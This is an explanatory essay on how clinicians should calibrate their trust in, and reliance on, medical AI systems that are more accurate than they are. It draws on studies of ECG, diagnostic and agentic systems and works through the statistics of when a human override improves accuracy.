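# Calibrating clinicians' trust in medical AI that is more accurate than they are

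## What calibrated trust in clinical AI means

A clinician who works with an AI system has to decide in each case how much to rely on it. The system may be a program that flags at-risk patients from a heart trace, or a language model that names a diagnosis from a written record. Trust in such a system is calibrated when it matches the system's accuracy on the kind of case at hand. The idea comes from research on autopilots and industrial controls, which sought to help operators decide when to rely on the machine. On some medical tasks, AI systems are now right more often than the clinicians who supervise them, and that changes what calibrated trust requires.

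In February 2025 a 45-year-old man came to a New York emergency room after four days of coughing and worsening breathlessness. He had recently breathed wildfire smoke and his chest X-ray was clear, so the doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home. They had also taken an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. EchoNext, an AI program that looks for structural heart disease in ECGs, rated him high risk. The hospital called him back a week later for an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. According to The Star's *Doctors thought it was asthma. AI flagged a serious heart problem* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, his heart was pumping out just 10% of its blood with each beat. He eventually had a heart transplant.

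The program also has the better record. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* reports that, across 3,200 ECG reviews, the program's detection accuracy was 77%, against 64% for cardiologists reading alone and 69% for cardiologists who had its help. A cardiologist who copied the program's answer every time would have scored 77%, so when the cardiologists who had its help departed from its answers, they lost more right answers than they gained. AJMC (2025) quotes the developers as writing that this "warrants further exploration".

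The asthma case is a slightly messy example of a clinician disagreeing with a better system. Neither account describes the emergency doctors seeing the flag before they discharged the patient, so they seem to have contradicted the program without knowing it. The physician Prasad argues in *AI will beat your doctor but a NYTimes story and NatMed paper* that a breathless 45-year-old smoker with an abnormal ECG and a raised cardiac marker should have had a full heart work-up even without AI. Pierre Elias, who led the program's development and founded a company to market it (the hospital has also invested), told the Times that many ECGs are abnormal and that scanning everyone with an abnormal one would "probably bankrupt healthcare".

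All this affects how much credit the AI deserves, but it matters less to a doctor who has the flag on the screen and a patient who looks like an asthma case. When the hospital ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients, it flagged about 9% of them. Roughly half of those flagged went on to have a scan, and nearly three-quarters of the scans found disease. If the scanned patients were typical of those flagged, which they may not have been, doctors who dismissed flags would have been wrong about three times in four.

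### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See's influential 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A clinician's trust in an AI system is the belief that they can depend on its output, and researchers measure it by asking clinicians. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians in which 75% expressed trust in AI for stable ward patients and 44% for critically ill ones. That drop is good calibration only if the AI performs worse for critically ill patients, which an opinion survey can't establish.

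Reliance is whether the clinician follows the AI's output, and researchers measure it by observing decisions. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and automation bias is the tendency that produces it. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI when it is right, and algorithm aversion is the tendency that produces it. An override is a final decision, good or bad, that follows the clinician's own judgment against the AI's output.

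If an AI is right on 90% of 1,000 cases and clinicians working alone are right on 80%, clinicians can over-rely on the AI only in the 100 cases it gets wrong, but they can under-rely on it in the other 900.

(There is a wrinkle in these definitions. A clinician who would have made the same mistake unaided, and then agrees with a wrong AI, counts as over-reliant although the AI changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, found that some researchers count such cases and others leave them out. To tell the difference one has to record what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's answer.)

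Clinicians' trust in a program can differ from their reliance on it. For example, a doctor at the end of a night shift might have forty results to sign off. She thinks the program is unreliable and would say so on a questionnaire, but she accepts every result because checking each one would take ten minutes that she doesn't have. Lee and See describe the reverse case, in which operators trust an automated system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it.

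The experiment by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured both things at once. They gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 short fictional cases each. Every case came with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the 21 were deliberately wrong. The clinicians accepted or rejected each one and rated their trust on a seven-point scale before learning whether it was correct. Wrong advice got lower ratings, by about 0.8 of a point. The clinicians still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, exactly half, and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, about one in six. (Some of those rejections are really blanks, because one version of the task had a 45-second limit and the researchers counted no answer as a rejection. Without the blanks the figure is 13%.)

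Acceptance fell along with trust, from 84% of the correct advice to 50% of the wrong advice. But users still accepted far too much of the wrong advice, and a hospital could not have learned this from the trust ratings alone. These rates probably don't carry over to an AI that outperforms its users, since this one was wrong more than half the time.

Outside medicine, trust and reliance diverged more sharply among students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026). They trusted their instructors more than AI but relied more on the AI, partly because of the social barriers to asking a person.

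Trust still matters. Lee and See write that it guides reliance but does not completely determine it. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, clinicians' prior attitudes to AI influenced how readily they accepted its recommendations in 10 of 11 studies. The review found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together, so there is little direct evidence on how closely the three are related.

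### From autopilots to "optimal trust"

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads operators to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting a system that could have helped, often because it gives false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must run it.

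Lee and See examined the role of trust in the misuse and disuse of automation. Their examples of misuse include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe disuse in paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers.

They also split well-placed trust into three parts. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts a program that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. A cardiologist could trust an ECG program about the right amount on average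 but trust it too much on valve disease and too little on heart failure.

Clinical software of that period mostly applied fixed rules, such as checks for dangerous drug combinations. According to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of this research, frequent and unspecific alerts could wear clinicians out and lower their trust. Asan, Bayrak and Choudhury (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trust in Healthcare*, then applied the idea of calibrated trust to clinicians and machine learning. They argued that a user with maximum trust accepts everything the AI produces, including its mistakes, which could be catastrophic in medicine. They proposed "optimal trust", in which the human and the AI each keep some scepticism about the other's decisions, because both can be wrong. The best level of scepticism depends on how capable each is. They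 added that nobody knew of a quantitative measure for the optimum.

In the 1,000 cases, a clinician with maximum trust gets 900 right. Scepticism improves on that only if the clinician catches enough of the AI's 100 errors to outweigh the correct answers they reject. A clinician who can't tell the AI's good outputs from its bad ones does best by accepting all of them. Asan and colleagues' statement that maximum trust does not "necessarily" give the best decisions allows for this case.

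Researchers have since proposed several candidates for the missing measure, but Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on which to use. Twenty of their 22 experiments tested novices rather than experts in the task.

Some of what Asan and colleagues wrote about AI's limits is out of date. They said that AI needs structured data, but in a study published in *Science* in April 2026, OpenAI's o1 (a 2024 model) worked from emergency records that the researchers had not preprocessed (eWeek, *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*). Asan and colleagues also said that a model built for one type of input cannot accept another. That is still true of a specialised tool like EchoNext, which takes only ECGs, but general models now handle text and images together.

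Their further claim that AI generally lacks common sense and misses what would be obvious to a person is now too broad. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) opens with a patient who had a blood clot in the lungs and was getting worse. The medical team suspected the medication was failing, but the AI, working from the records, correctly suspected that a history of lupus was the cause.

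Their warning about training data has held up better. They cite a skin-cancer program for which dark-skinned patients made up less than 5% of the training data. Such a program may deserve much less trust on those patients than its average accuracy suggests.

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) raise the more basic objection that calibrating trust requires a known right answer against which to judge the AI. They count medical diagnosis among the areas where researchers have applied the idea beyond its proper scope. That seems too strong for a diagnosis that a later scan can confirm, but about right for a choice between treatments that depends on what the patient wants.

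### What "accurate" means

Trust has to match something measurable. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, is the crudest measure. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test catches, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a 2026 review, one AI model found about 81% of patients with a blocked coronary artery from their ECGs, while the standard ECG criteria found about 33%. The model's specificity was above 90%.

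Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a blockage and the model's specificity is exactly 90%. The model catches 81 of the 100 and misses 19. It correctly clears 810 of the other 900 and raises 90 false alarms, so its accuracy is 89%. A program that answered "no blockage" for everyone would be 90% accurate but would miss all 100 patients who have one.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 have a blockage, the same model raises about eight true alarms and 99 false ones, and a doctor may well start to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley named neglect of the base rate as a frequent reason for the false alarms that lead to disuse.

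Clinicians can also rely on an AI's negative results. In a thought experiment in *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) describe a program with 95% sensitivity for lung nodules. A radiologist who gets a "no findings" result may examine the image less carefully, although the patient could be among the 5% whose nodules the program misses.

Many systems also attach a confidence score to each output, an estimate of the probability that the output is correct. The score is calibrated if outputs with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. Calibrated trust is a property of the clinician, not the software, and clinicians can trust a system too much or too little even when its scores are calibrated.

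### When the AI is the better party

When the AI is more accurate than the clinician, the clinician is more often the one who is wrong when they disagree. In the running example, the clinicians make 200 errors and the AI makes 100, so the cases in which only the AI is right must outnumber those in which only the clinician is right by 100. A clinician therefore needs a specific reason to override the AI. The clearest is what the psychologist Paul Meehl called a broken-leg case, in which the clinician knows a decisive fact that the algorithm does not take into account.

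For someone who has to introduce such a system, or judge how well somebody else did it, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Measure the AI and the clinicians on the same cases. Studies in which AI beat physicians are a reason to look, but the local patients may be different.
2. Work out how much reliance those measurements justify, for each kind of case as well as overall.
3. Test the two together. Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right when a clinician decides with the AI's output in view. Complementarity means that team accuracy is higher than that of the clinician alone and of the AI alone. The cardiologists with EchoNext improved on their own score without reaching the program's.
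4. Decide who has the final say. One arrangement is deferral, in which the AI decides the cases it is sure of and passes the rest to a clinician.
5. Choose an explanation, meaning anything beside the output that gives the reasons for it (a heat map, similar cases, a written rationale, linked sources). It should help the clinician check the output.
6. Decide how to show confidence and when the advice appears. In a human-first design the clinician commits to a judgment before seeing the AI's output; in an AI-first design the output is there from the start.
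7. Train the clinicians, then keep monitoring what they actually do with the advice.
8. Find out whether liability and regulation push them towards following the AI or overriding it, since either pressure can move reliance without touching trust.

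## Measuring the AI and the clinicians on the same cases

If a program is 90% accurate in its vendor's study and a hospital's doctors are 80% accurate in the hospital's own audit, we can't tell which is better, because the vendor may have had easier patients. A fair test gives the program and the doctors the same cases, with the same information about each, and scores their answers against a diagnosis that neither supplied. The doctors should be the ones who will use the program, and the patients should be the kind they see. The recent studies each meet some of these conditions, but none meets all of them.

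### Second opinions in a Boston emergency department

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest. In this *Science* study, researchers took the raw emergency records of 76 real patients and cut off each record at three points: triage by a nurse, assessment by the emergency doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses.

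*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes how two other attending physicians determined the right answers. They read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and independently wrote down a final diagnosis before settling their differences. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The blinding seems to have worked, because when asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

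A list counted as right if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right on 51 patients and the better physician on 42. By admission, the gap had narrowed to two patients. The differences were statistically significant (too large to attribute easily to chance) only at the first two stages.

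The test was fair partly because o1 and the doctors both worked only from text, without most of what a doctor normally has. Neither could see or listen to the patient or look at a scan. As Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the task was to give a second opinion, which is different from making decisions in real time. By the later stages, the text also included the treating doctors' own assessments, so o1's 81.6% doesn't show what it could do without a doctor writing notes first.

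Other features of the study limit how far its result generalizes. The physicians were internists, but emergency staff make the decisions at triage. Every patient was ill enough to be admitted, so the sample could not have included someone like the man with the supposed asthma, whom the doctors sent home. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, told Michigan Public that o1 would probably have done less impressively with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

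In the same paper, the gap was much larger on management, which means deciding what to do next for a patient. On five written cases, the preview version of o1 got a median score of 89%, against 34% for physicians with search engines and other conventional resources. The physicians' scores came from an earlier experiment in which 46 physicians answered the same questions. Although many physicians took part, there were only five cases, and a different five might have given quite a different gap.

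(Current models would probably score higher on all of this.)

### Newer systems and simulated patients

Kather (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a copy of a hospital record system. It interviews the patient by chat, orders tests, reads the results, prescribes and names a diagnosis. The "patient" is a second language model that answers from a real emergency patient's notes. Physicians worked through the same simulation under the same constraints. Nature Asia gives MIRA's accuracy as 87.8% and the physicians' as 78.1%. (It attributes the second figure to a panel of six, but the case counts in the paper's supplement fit a group of four board-certified physicians.)

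The simulation returned no result when MIRA or a physician ordered a test that the real patient never had. The team removed a few cases in which the record lacked the core evidence for the diagnosis. Every patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, the cardiologist Topol lists this narrow range and the very small group of physicians among the study's limitations.

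MIRA also wasn't better at everything. In 46 cases only the physicians chose the imaging that the hospital had used, and in 22 only MIRA did. For blood tests, MIRA led 251 to 45. Neither result shows very clearly who chose better, because the standard was whatever the original hospital had ordered, including routine panels that the patient may not have needed. Still, a hospital that buys such a system for its diagnoses shouldn't assume that the system's test orders are equally good.

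*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the format used to test Microsoft's MAI-DxO. A doctor or an AI works towards a diagnosis step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports diagnostic accuracy of 83.2% for MAI-DxO and 36.1% for generalist physicians on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On 325 emergency encounters, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

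The journal's cases are among the hardest in medicine, so 36.1% is a very poor guide to how often a hospital's doctors are right on an ordinary day. On the emergency encounters, the system's lead fell from 47 points to about 34, which is still very large. The answers to published cases may also have been in the model's training data. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing the o1 preview's results on journal cases from before and after its training data ended. It scored 79.8% on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

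The size of the AI's lead depends on which doctors it is compared with. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared a system called Doctorina with eight individual physicians on primary care cases. Its lead in listing the right diagnosis first ranged from 6.7 percentage points over one physician to 46.7 over another. With about 30 cases per physician, those leads amount to 2 cases and 14 cases. MIRA's lead also grew, from about 10 points to 16, when it was compared with a group of mixed seniority. A hospital that wants an AI for its night-shift residents should therefore test it against them.

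### A clinic where the doctors kept up

The results were different when doctors saw patients in person. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE interviewed 100 real patients by text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic, and 98 of them went on to see a clinician there. Evaluators rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and plans without knowing which was which.

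The raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses, or in how safe and appropriate their plans were. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses contained the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases, and its first choice was right in 55.

The clinicians had information that AMIE didn't, because they could examine their patients and order tests. They also received AMIE's transcript, with its list of possible diagnoses, before the visit, though in 16 of 60 survey responses they said they hadn't had a chance to read it. So the tie could mean that the two reason about equally well, that AMIE reasons better and the examination made up the difference, or that AMIE's list helped the clinicians catch up.

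The reference diagnosis was also weaker. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and it was often just what the clinician had concluded at the visit. Scoring AMIE against such a diagnosis partly measures how far AMIE agrees with clinicians. AMIE scored somewhat higher on those cases than on the 46 with a confirming test.

The patients were unusual too. They needed a laptop or desktop computer, and only 39% said they were 50 or older, although people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits in those months. For these reasons, the study is decent evidence that an AI's lead on written cases can disappear in a real clinic, but poor evidence about whether the AI or the clinicians would do better with the same facts.

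### The four-cell table

Even a fair test loses most of its value if the report gives only the two accuracy percentages. In the running example, the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the clinicians on 800. If their errors are independent, so that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder than usual for the clinicians, then both are right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 720 cases. By the same method, only the AI is right on 180, only the clinicians are right on 80, and both are wrong on 20.

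| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| **AI wrong** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The accuracy totals don't determine how many cases fall in each cell of the table. If the clinicians were right only on cases that the AI also got right, the table would show 800 both right, 100 only the AI right, 0 only the clinician right and 100 both wrong. At the other extreme, the clinicians could be right on all 100 of the AI's errors, and the counts would be 700, 200, 100 and 0. In all three tables, the AI is 90% accurate and the clinicians are 80% accurate. In the first extreme, a clinician can't correct any of the AI's errors, while in the second, a clinician who knew when to override the AI could bring the team to 100%. The number of cases that only the clinician got right is therefore the maximum number of errors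 that overrides can correct.

The same applies to the Boston results. If o1 was right on 51 of 76 patients at triage and the better physician was right on 42, that physician could have been right on anywhere from none to all of the 25 patients o1 got wrong.

Kather reports that, of the 311 cases that both MIRA and the board-certified physicians handled, MIRA alone was right on 48 and the physicians alone were right on 18. These paired counts and the two accuracies determine how many cases both got right and how many both got wrong.

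| | Actual cases | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 225 | 213 |
| Only MIRA right | 48 | 60 |
| Only the physicians right | 18 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 8 |

MIRA and the physicians tended to fail on the same patients. The physicians were right on 18 of the 38 cases that MIRA got wrong, compared with the 30 expected if their errors were independent. Such overlap would be expected if some cases are simply hard, and it suggests that the 80 in the running example is somewhat high. With the same overlap as in MIRA's cases, it would be about 47.

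A hospital also needs the paired counts to check that the AI's lead isn't due to chance. The usual method is McNemar's test, which ignores the cases where both were right or both were wrong, because those cases don't show which is more accurate. If MIRA and the physicians were equally accurate, each of the remaining 66 cases would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 48 to 18 would then happen about three times in 10,000.

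Suppose a hospital tests an AI and its clinicians on the same 100 cases, and the AI is right on 90 and the clinicians on 80. These percentages can be convincing or rather weak evidence that the AI is more accurate, depending on how much the errors overlap. If the clinicians were never right where the AI was wrong, the AI alone was right on 10 cases and the clinicians alone on none. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 500 tries. If their errors were independent, the split would be 18 to 8, which has about a one in 13 probability by the same test. With 200 cases and independent errors, the split would be 36 to 16, and the probability falls below 1%.

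### Subgroups, rare diseases and local patients

An AI that is more accurate than clinicians on average may still be less accurate for some groups of patients. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients are over 85, and the AI is right on 60 of them and on 840 of the other 900. Its average is still 90%. If the clinicians are right on 80% of both groups, they are 20 points more accurate than the AI on the oldest patients. A hospital that looked only at the average would mistakenly tell its geriatricians to trust the AI over their own judgment for these patients.

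Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield makes this complaint about the Boston study in the Science Media Centre round-up. A gap of 67% to 55% is genuine, Xing accepts, but there is no analysis of where or for whom the model fails, and its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients or people who don't speak English. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London adds that success on Boston cases tells one little about a 78-year-old with a head injury in London. (Faisal leads a project to build a British and European alternative, but the point stands.)

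A program that misses every case of a rare disease, one found in 5 of 1,000 patients, loses only half a percentage point of overall accuracy. On a set of teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues looked separately at the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. The o1 preview included a median of 92% of them in its lists of possible diagnoses, which was not significantly better than the results for attending physicians or residents, although its written reasoning was clearly better than theirs.

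Reporting accuracy for each subgroup would help, but estimates from small subgroups are imprecise. If an AI is right on 45 of 50 patients, its estimated accuracy is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true accuracies that fit the result) of about 79% to 96%. It could therefore be slightly less accurate than clinicians who are right 80% of the time. If it is right on 450 of 500 patients, the interval narrows to about 87% to 92%. But for a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, finding even 50 cases means going through the records of about 50,000 people. A hospital can pool cases with other hospitals or search its archive for more. If neither yields enough, it should treat the AI's accuracy on that disease as unknown.

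Checking many subgroups creates the opposite risk, that one will stand out by luck. MIRA's best result was on pancreatitis, where only MIRA was right on 8 cases and only the physicians were right on 1. Taken by itself, this looks significant, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. After correcting for the eight conditions tested, the figure is 31%. It is better to choose the few subgroups that matter before looking at the results.

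A hospital can run a local test on past records instead of live patients. It draws a random sample of recent patients whose outcomes are now known and cuts each record off at the moment of decision. The AI and the clinicians who would use it then answer separately, and doctors who didn't treat those patients determine the right answer from the full record. The model is also unlikely to have seen recent local records in training. The test leaves out anything a clinician would have noticed at the bedside, so it probably makes the AI look slightly better against the clinicians than it would in practice.

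The result may not hold if the equipment or software changes. An imaging program may do worse on a new scanner, and a language model may do worse once the hospital moves to a shorter template for triage notes. The model can also change. Halfway through the AMIE study, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash to cut delays. They expected only a minimal loss of quality, but the 90% is an average over two models. After any such change, a hospital should repeat the comparison on fresh cases, in addition to the routine monitoring that every such system needs.

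## Working out how much reliance the measurements justify

On yes-or-no decisions, it would be a mistake for clinicians to follow an AI only as often as it is right. If the AI is right on 90% of a hospital's patients, a clinician who always follows it is also right on 90%. One who follows it in a random 90% of cases and reverses it in the rest is right on 82%: 81% from following correct answers (0.9 × 0.9) and 1% from reversing wrong ones (0.1 × 0.1). The random reversals spoil nine correct answers for every error they fix.

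Clinicians don't usually override at random, so the same agreement rate can go with very different results. Agreeing with the AI on 90% of 1,000 cases means overriding it on 100. If those happen to be the AI's 100 errors, the team gets all 1,000 right. If the AI was right on every one of them, the team gets 800. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, did the same sum for an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and users who agree with it two-thirds of the time. Team accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. (For the same AI at 90% agreement, they print a range of 43.3% to 77.7%. This looks like a slip, because overriding one case in ten can't move accuracy by more than ten points. It should be 56.7% to 76.7%.)

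The agreement rate also counts agreement that the AI didn't cause. In the running example, with independent errors, the clinicians and the AI reach the same answer on 740 cases before either has seen the other's, so a clinician who never looked at the AI's answers would still agree with it 74% of the time. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the two already agreed. Reliance therefore has to be measured on the 260 cases where they initially disagreed. One measure in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. A clinician who never looked at the AI's answers would score zero on this measure.

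### When an override pays

On a yes-or-no question, overriding the AI improves the team's accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. When a clinician and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right, so overriding a wrong answer gains the team one correct case and overriding a right answer loses it one. Suppose the AI alone would get 900 cases right and clinicians override it 60 times. If the AI was wrong in 35 of those cases, the team gets 900 + 35 − 25 = 910 right. If it was wrong in only 25, the team gets 900 + 25 − 35 = 890 right.

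Doing better than the AI is hard because the AI is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, or 69%. Clinicians who override it every time they disagree are only as accurate as they are working alone, at 80%. To do better than the AI, they need to override it selectively, in cases where they are more likely to be right than it is.

How well they pick comes down to two numbers. Let q be the share of the 80 disagreements in which the clinician is right that end in an override, and let r be the share of the 180 in which the clinician is wrong that end in one. (*Knowing About Knowing* reports q as relative positive self-reliance and 1 − r as relative positive AI reliance.) If clinicians leave agreed answers alone, then:

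team accuracy = 0.90 + 0.08q − 0.18r

| q | r | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80 | 180 | 80.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 40 | 90 | 85.0% |
| 80% | 40% | 64 | 72 | 89.2% |
| 50% | 20% | 40 | 36 | 90.4% |
| 80% | 20% | 64 | 36 | 92.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 80 | 0 | 98.0% |

The team beats the AI only if 0.08q is larger than 0.18r, so clinicians must be more than 2.25 times as likely to stick to their answer when they are right as when they are wrong. In the third row, they are only twice as likely to do so, so the team does slightly worse than the AI alone.

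With independent errors, the required ratio is the AI's odds of being right divided by the clinicians' odds. If the AI is right on 90% of cases and the clinicians on 80%, their odds are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the required ratio is 9/4, or 2.25. An AI that is right on 97% has odds of about 32 to 1, which raises the required ratio to about 8. Clinicians with the skill in the fifth row, whose ratio is 4, lift the 90% AI to 92.8%. With the same skill, they make about 19 good overrides and 39 bad ones per 1,000 cases with the 97% AI, lowering accuracy to 95%. A hospital that upgrades its AI should therefore redo this calculation before keeping its old advice about when to override.

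It should also use its own paired counts instead of assuming independence. In the MIRA comparison, only the AI was right on 48 cases and only the physicians on 18, so the physicians would have needed a ratio of about 2.7. Independent errors would have put it at 2. (Those were diagnoses rather than yes-or-no answers, but cases that both get wrong don't affect the ratio, since overriding there gains and loses nothing.)

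Doing the sum separately for each kind of case can change the answer completely. Take the hospital where the AI is right on 60 of 100 patients over 85 and on 840 of the other 900, while clinicians are right on 80% of both groups. Among the oldest patients, with independent errors, the clinicians alone are right on 32 and the AI alone on 12. Clinicians who override every disagreement in that group and none in the other will get 80 + 840 = 920 right, compared with the AI's 900. They don't need any talent for spotting the AI's errors in individual patients, only the knowledge that it does badly on very old ones. (Deferral, in which the AI passes some cases to a clinician, can exploit the same kind of difference.)

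The counts can also change once clinicians start using the AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes how assistance can leave people's accuracy unchanged while pulling their answers towards the AI's. Suppose clinicians were right on 80% of cases, whether or not the AI was right, and are now right on 85% of the cases the AI gets right and 35% of those it gets wrong. They are still right on 800 cases (765 + 35), so an audit of their accuracy alone would show no change. But the number of AI errors they could correct has dropped from 80 to 35, and the ratio they need has risen from 2.25 to almost 3.9.

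### The override rule as a theorem

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) formalizes the override rule as a condition called Human Correction: when the final decision follows the human against the AI, the AI is more likely to be wrong than right. The paper proves that if the AI is more accurate than the human and the team keeps every answer on which the two agree, Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for complementarity.

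If the team keeps every answer on which the clinician and the AI agree, its number of right answers is the AI's number, plus the overrides that correct an AI error, minus the overrides that replace a right answer with a wrong one. The team is therefore more accurate than the AI exactly when the good overrides outnumber the bad ones. In that case it is also more accurate than the clinicians alone, because they are less accurate than the AI.

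The theorem assumes that the correct answer is either yes or no, and it treats all errors as equally serious. The errors don't have to be independent, but applying the theorem requires a record of the clinician's first answer.

The yes-or-no assumption matters for diagnosis because clinicians choosing from a long list of diseases can replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose they override 100 of the AI's diagnoses, and the AI was right in 40 of those cases, the clinicians were right in 30, and both were wrong in the other 30. The AI was wrong in 60% of the overridden cases, yet overriding it leaves ten fewer correct diagnoses. With many possible answers, overrides can improve accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, but that is not enough. The clinicians' answers must also be right more often than the answers they replace.

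The assumption that clinicians keep any answer the AI confirms is easier to drop. They occasionally abandon one, and Campagner and colleagues' most general result counts these cases too. Suppose clinicians make 64 good overrides and 36 bad ones, a net gain of 28. They also wrongly change 30 answers that they and the AI both had right, and correct 5 that both had wrong, a net loss of 25. The team then beats the AI by 3 cases instead of 28.

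Campagner and colleagues also show that complementarity is different from what many researchers call appropriate reliance. In their version, reliance is appropriate if clinicians who start out wrong accept correct advice more often than they reject it, and clinicians who start out right reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. In the running example, q = 60% and r = 40% pass both tests. The team's score is 900 + 48 − 72 = 876, which is worse than the AI's. A hospital could meet this standard of appropriate reliance and still lose patients the benefit of the better system. (Their seven clinical datasets bear on how often real clinicians manage Human Correction.)

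### Relying the right amount, on the right cases

The theorem is a test for overrides that clinicians have already made. When deciding whether to override the AI in a new case, clinicians need some way to judge whether they are likely to be right, and the most obvious guide is how sure they are.

Suppose the clinicians in the running example feel sure in 65 of the 260 disagreements and are right in 52 of those. In the other 195, they are right in only 28. If they override the AI in the 65 and defer to it in the rest, the team gets 900 + 52 − 13 = 939 cases right. If they never override it, the team gets 900 right, and if they always do, 800. Accuracy rises with reliance on the AI, peaks when clinicians defer in three-quarters of the disagreements, and then falls.

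*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives this inverted U for workers who take the AI's answer whenever their own chance of being right is below some cutoff. The best cutoff equals the AI's accuracy. With a 90% accurate AI, clinicians should keep their own answer if they were more than 90% likely to be right before seeing the AI's. On a yes-or-no question with independent errors, this is equivalent to being more than 50% likely to be right after learning that the AI disagrees. The best amount of reliance therefore depends on how often clinicians are that sure and on whether their confidence predicts when they are right. If they are right in 31% of disagreements however sure they feel, they should never override the AI, although their overall accuracy is the same 80%.

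This is also why no formula can turn accuracies of 90% and 80% into a correct override rate. Campagner and colleagues cite a result by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that a rule for combining two parties' answers generally can't achieve complementarity if it uses only their overall accuracies.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two ways of falling short of the peak. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker takes the AI's answer. The best possible score comes from an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks one. That decision-maker's reliance level is the appropriate one. The gap between the best score and a real clinician's then has two parts:

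- Reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to follow the AI as often as the real clinician does.
- Discrimination loss is the rest of the gap, which comes from following and overriding in the wrong cases.
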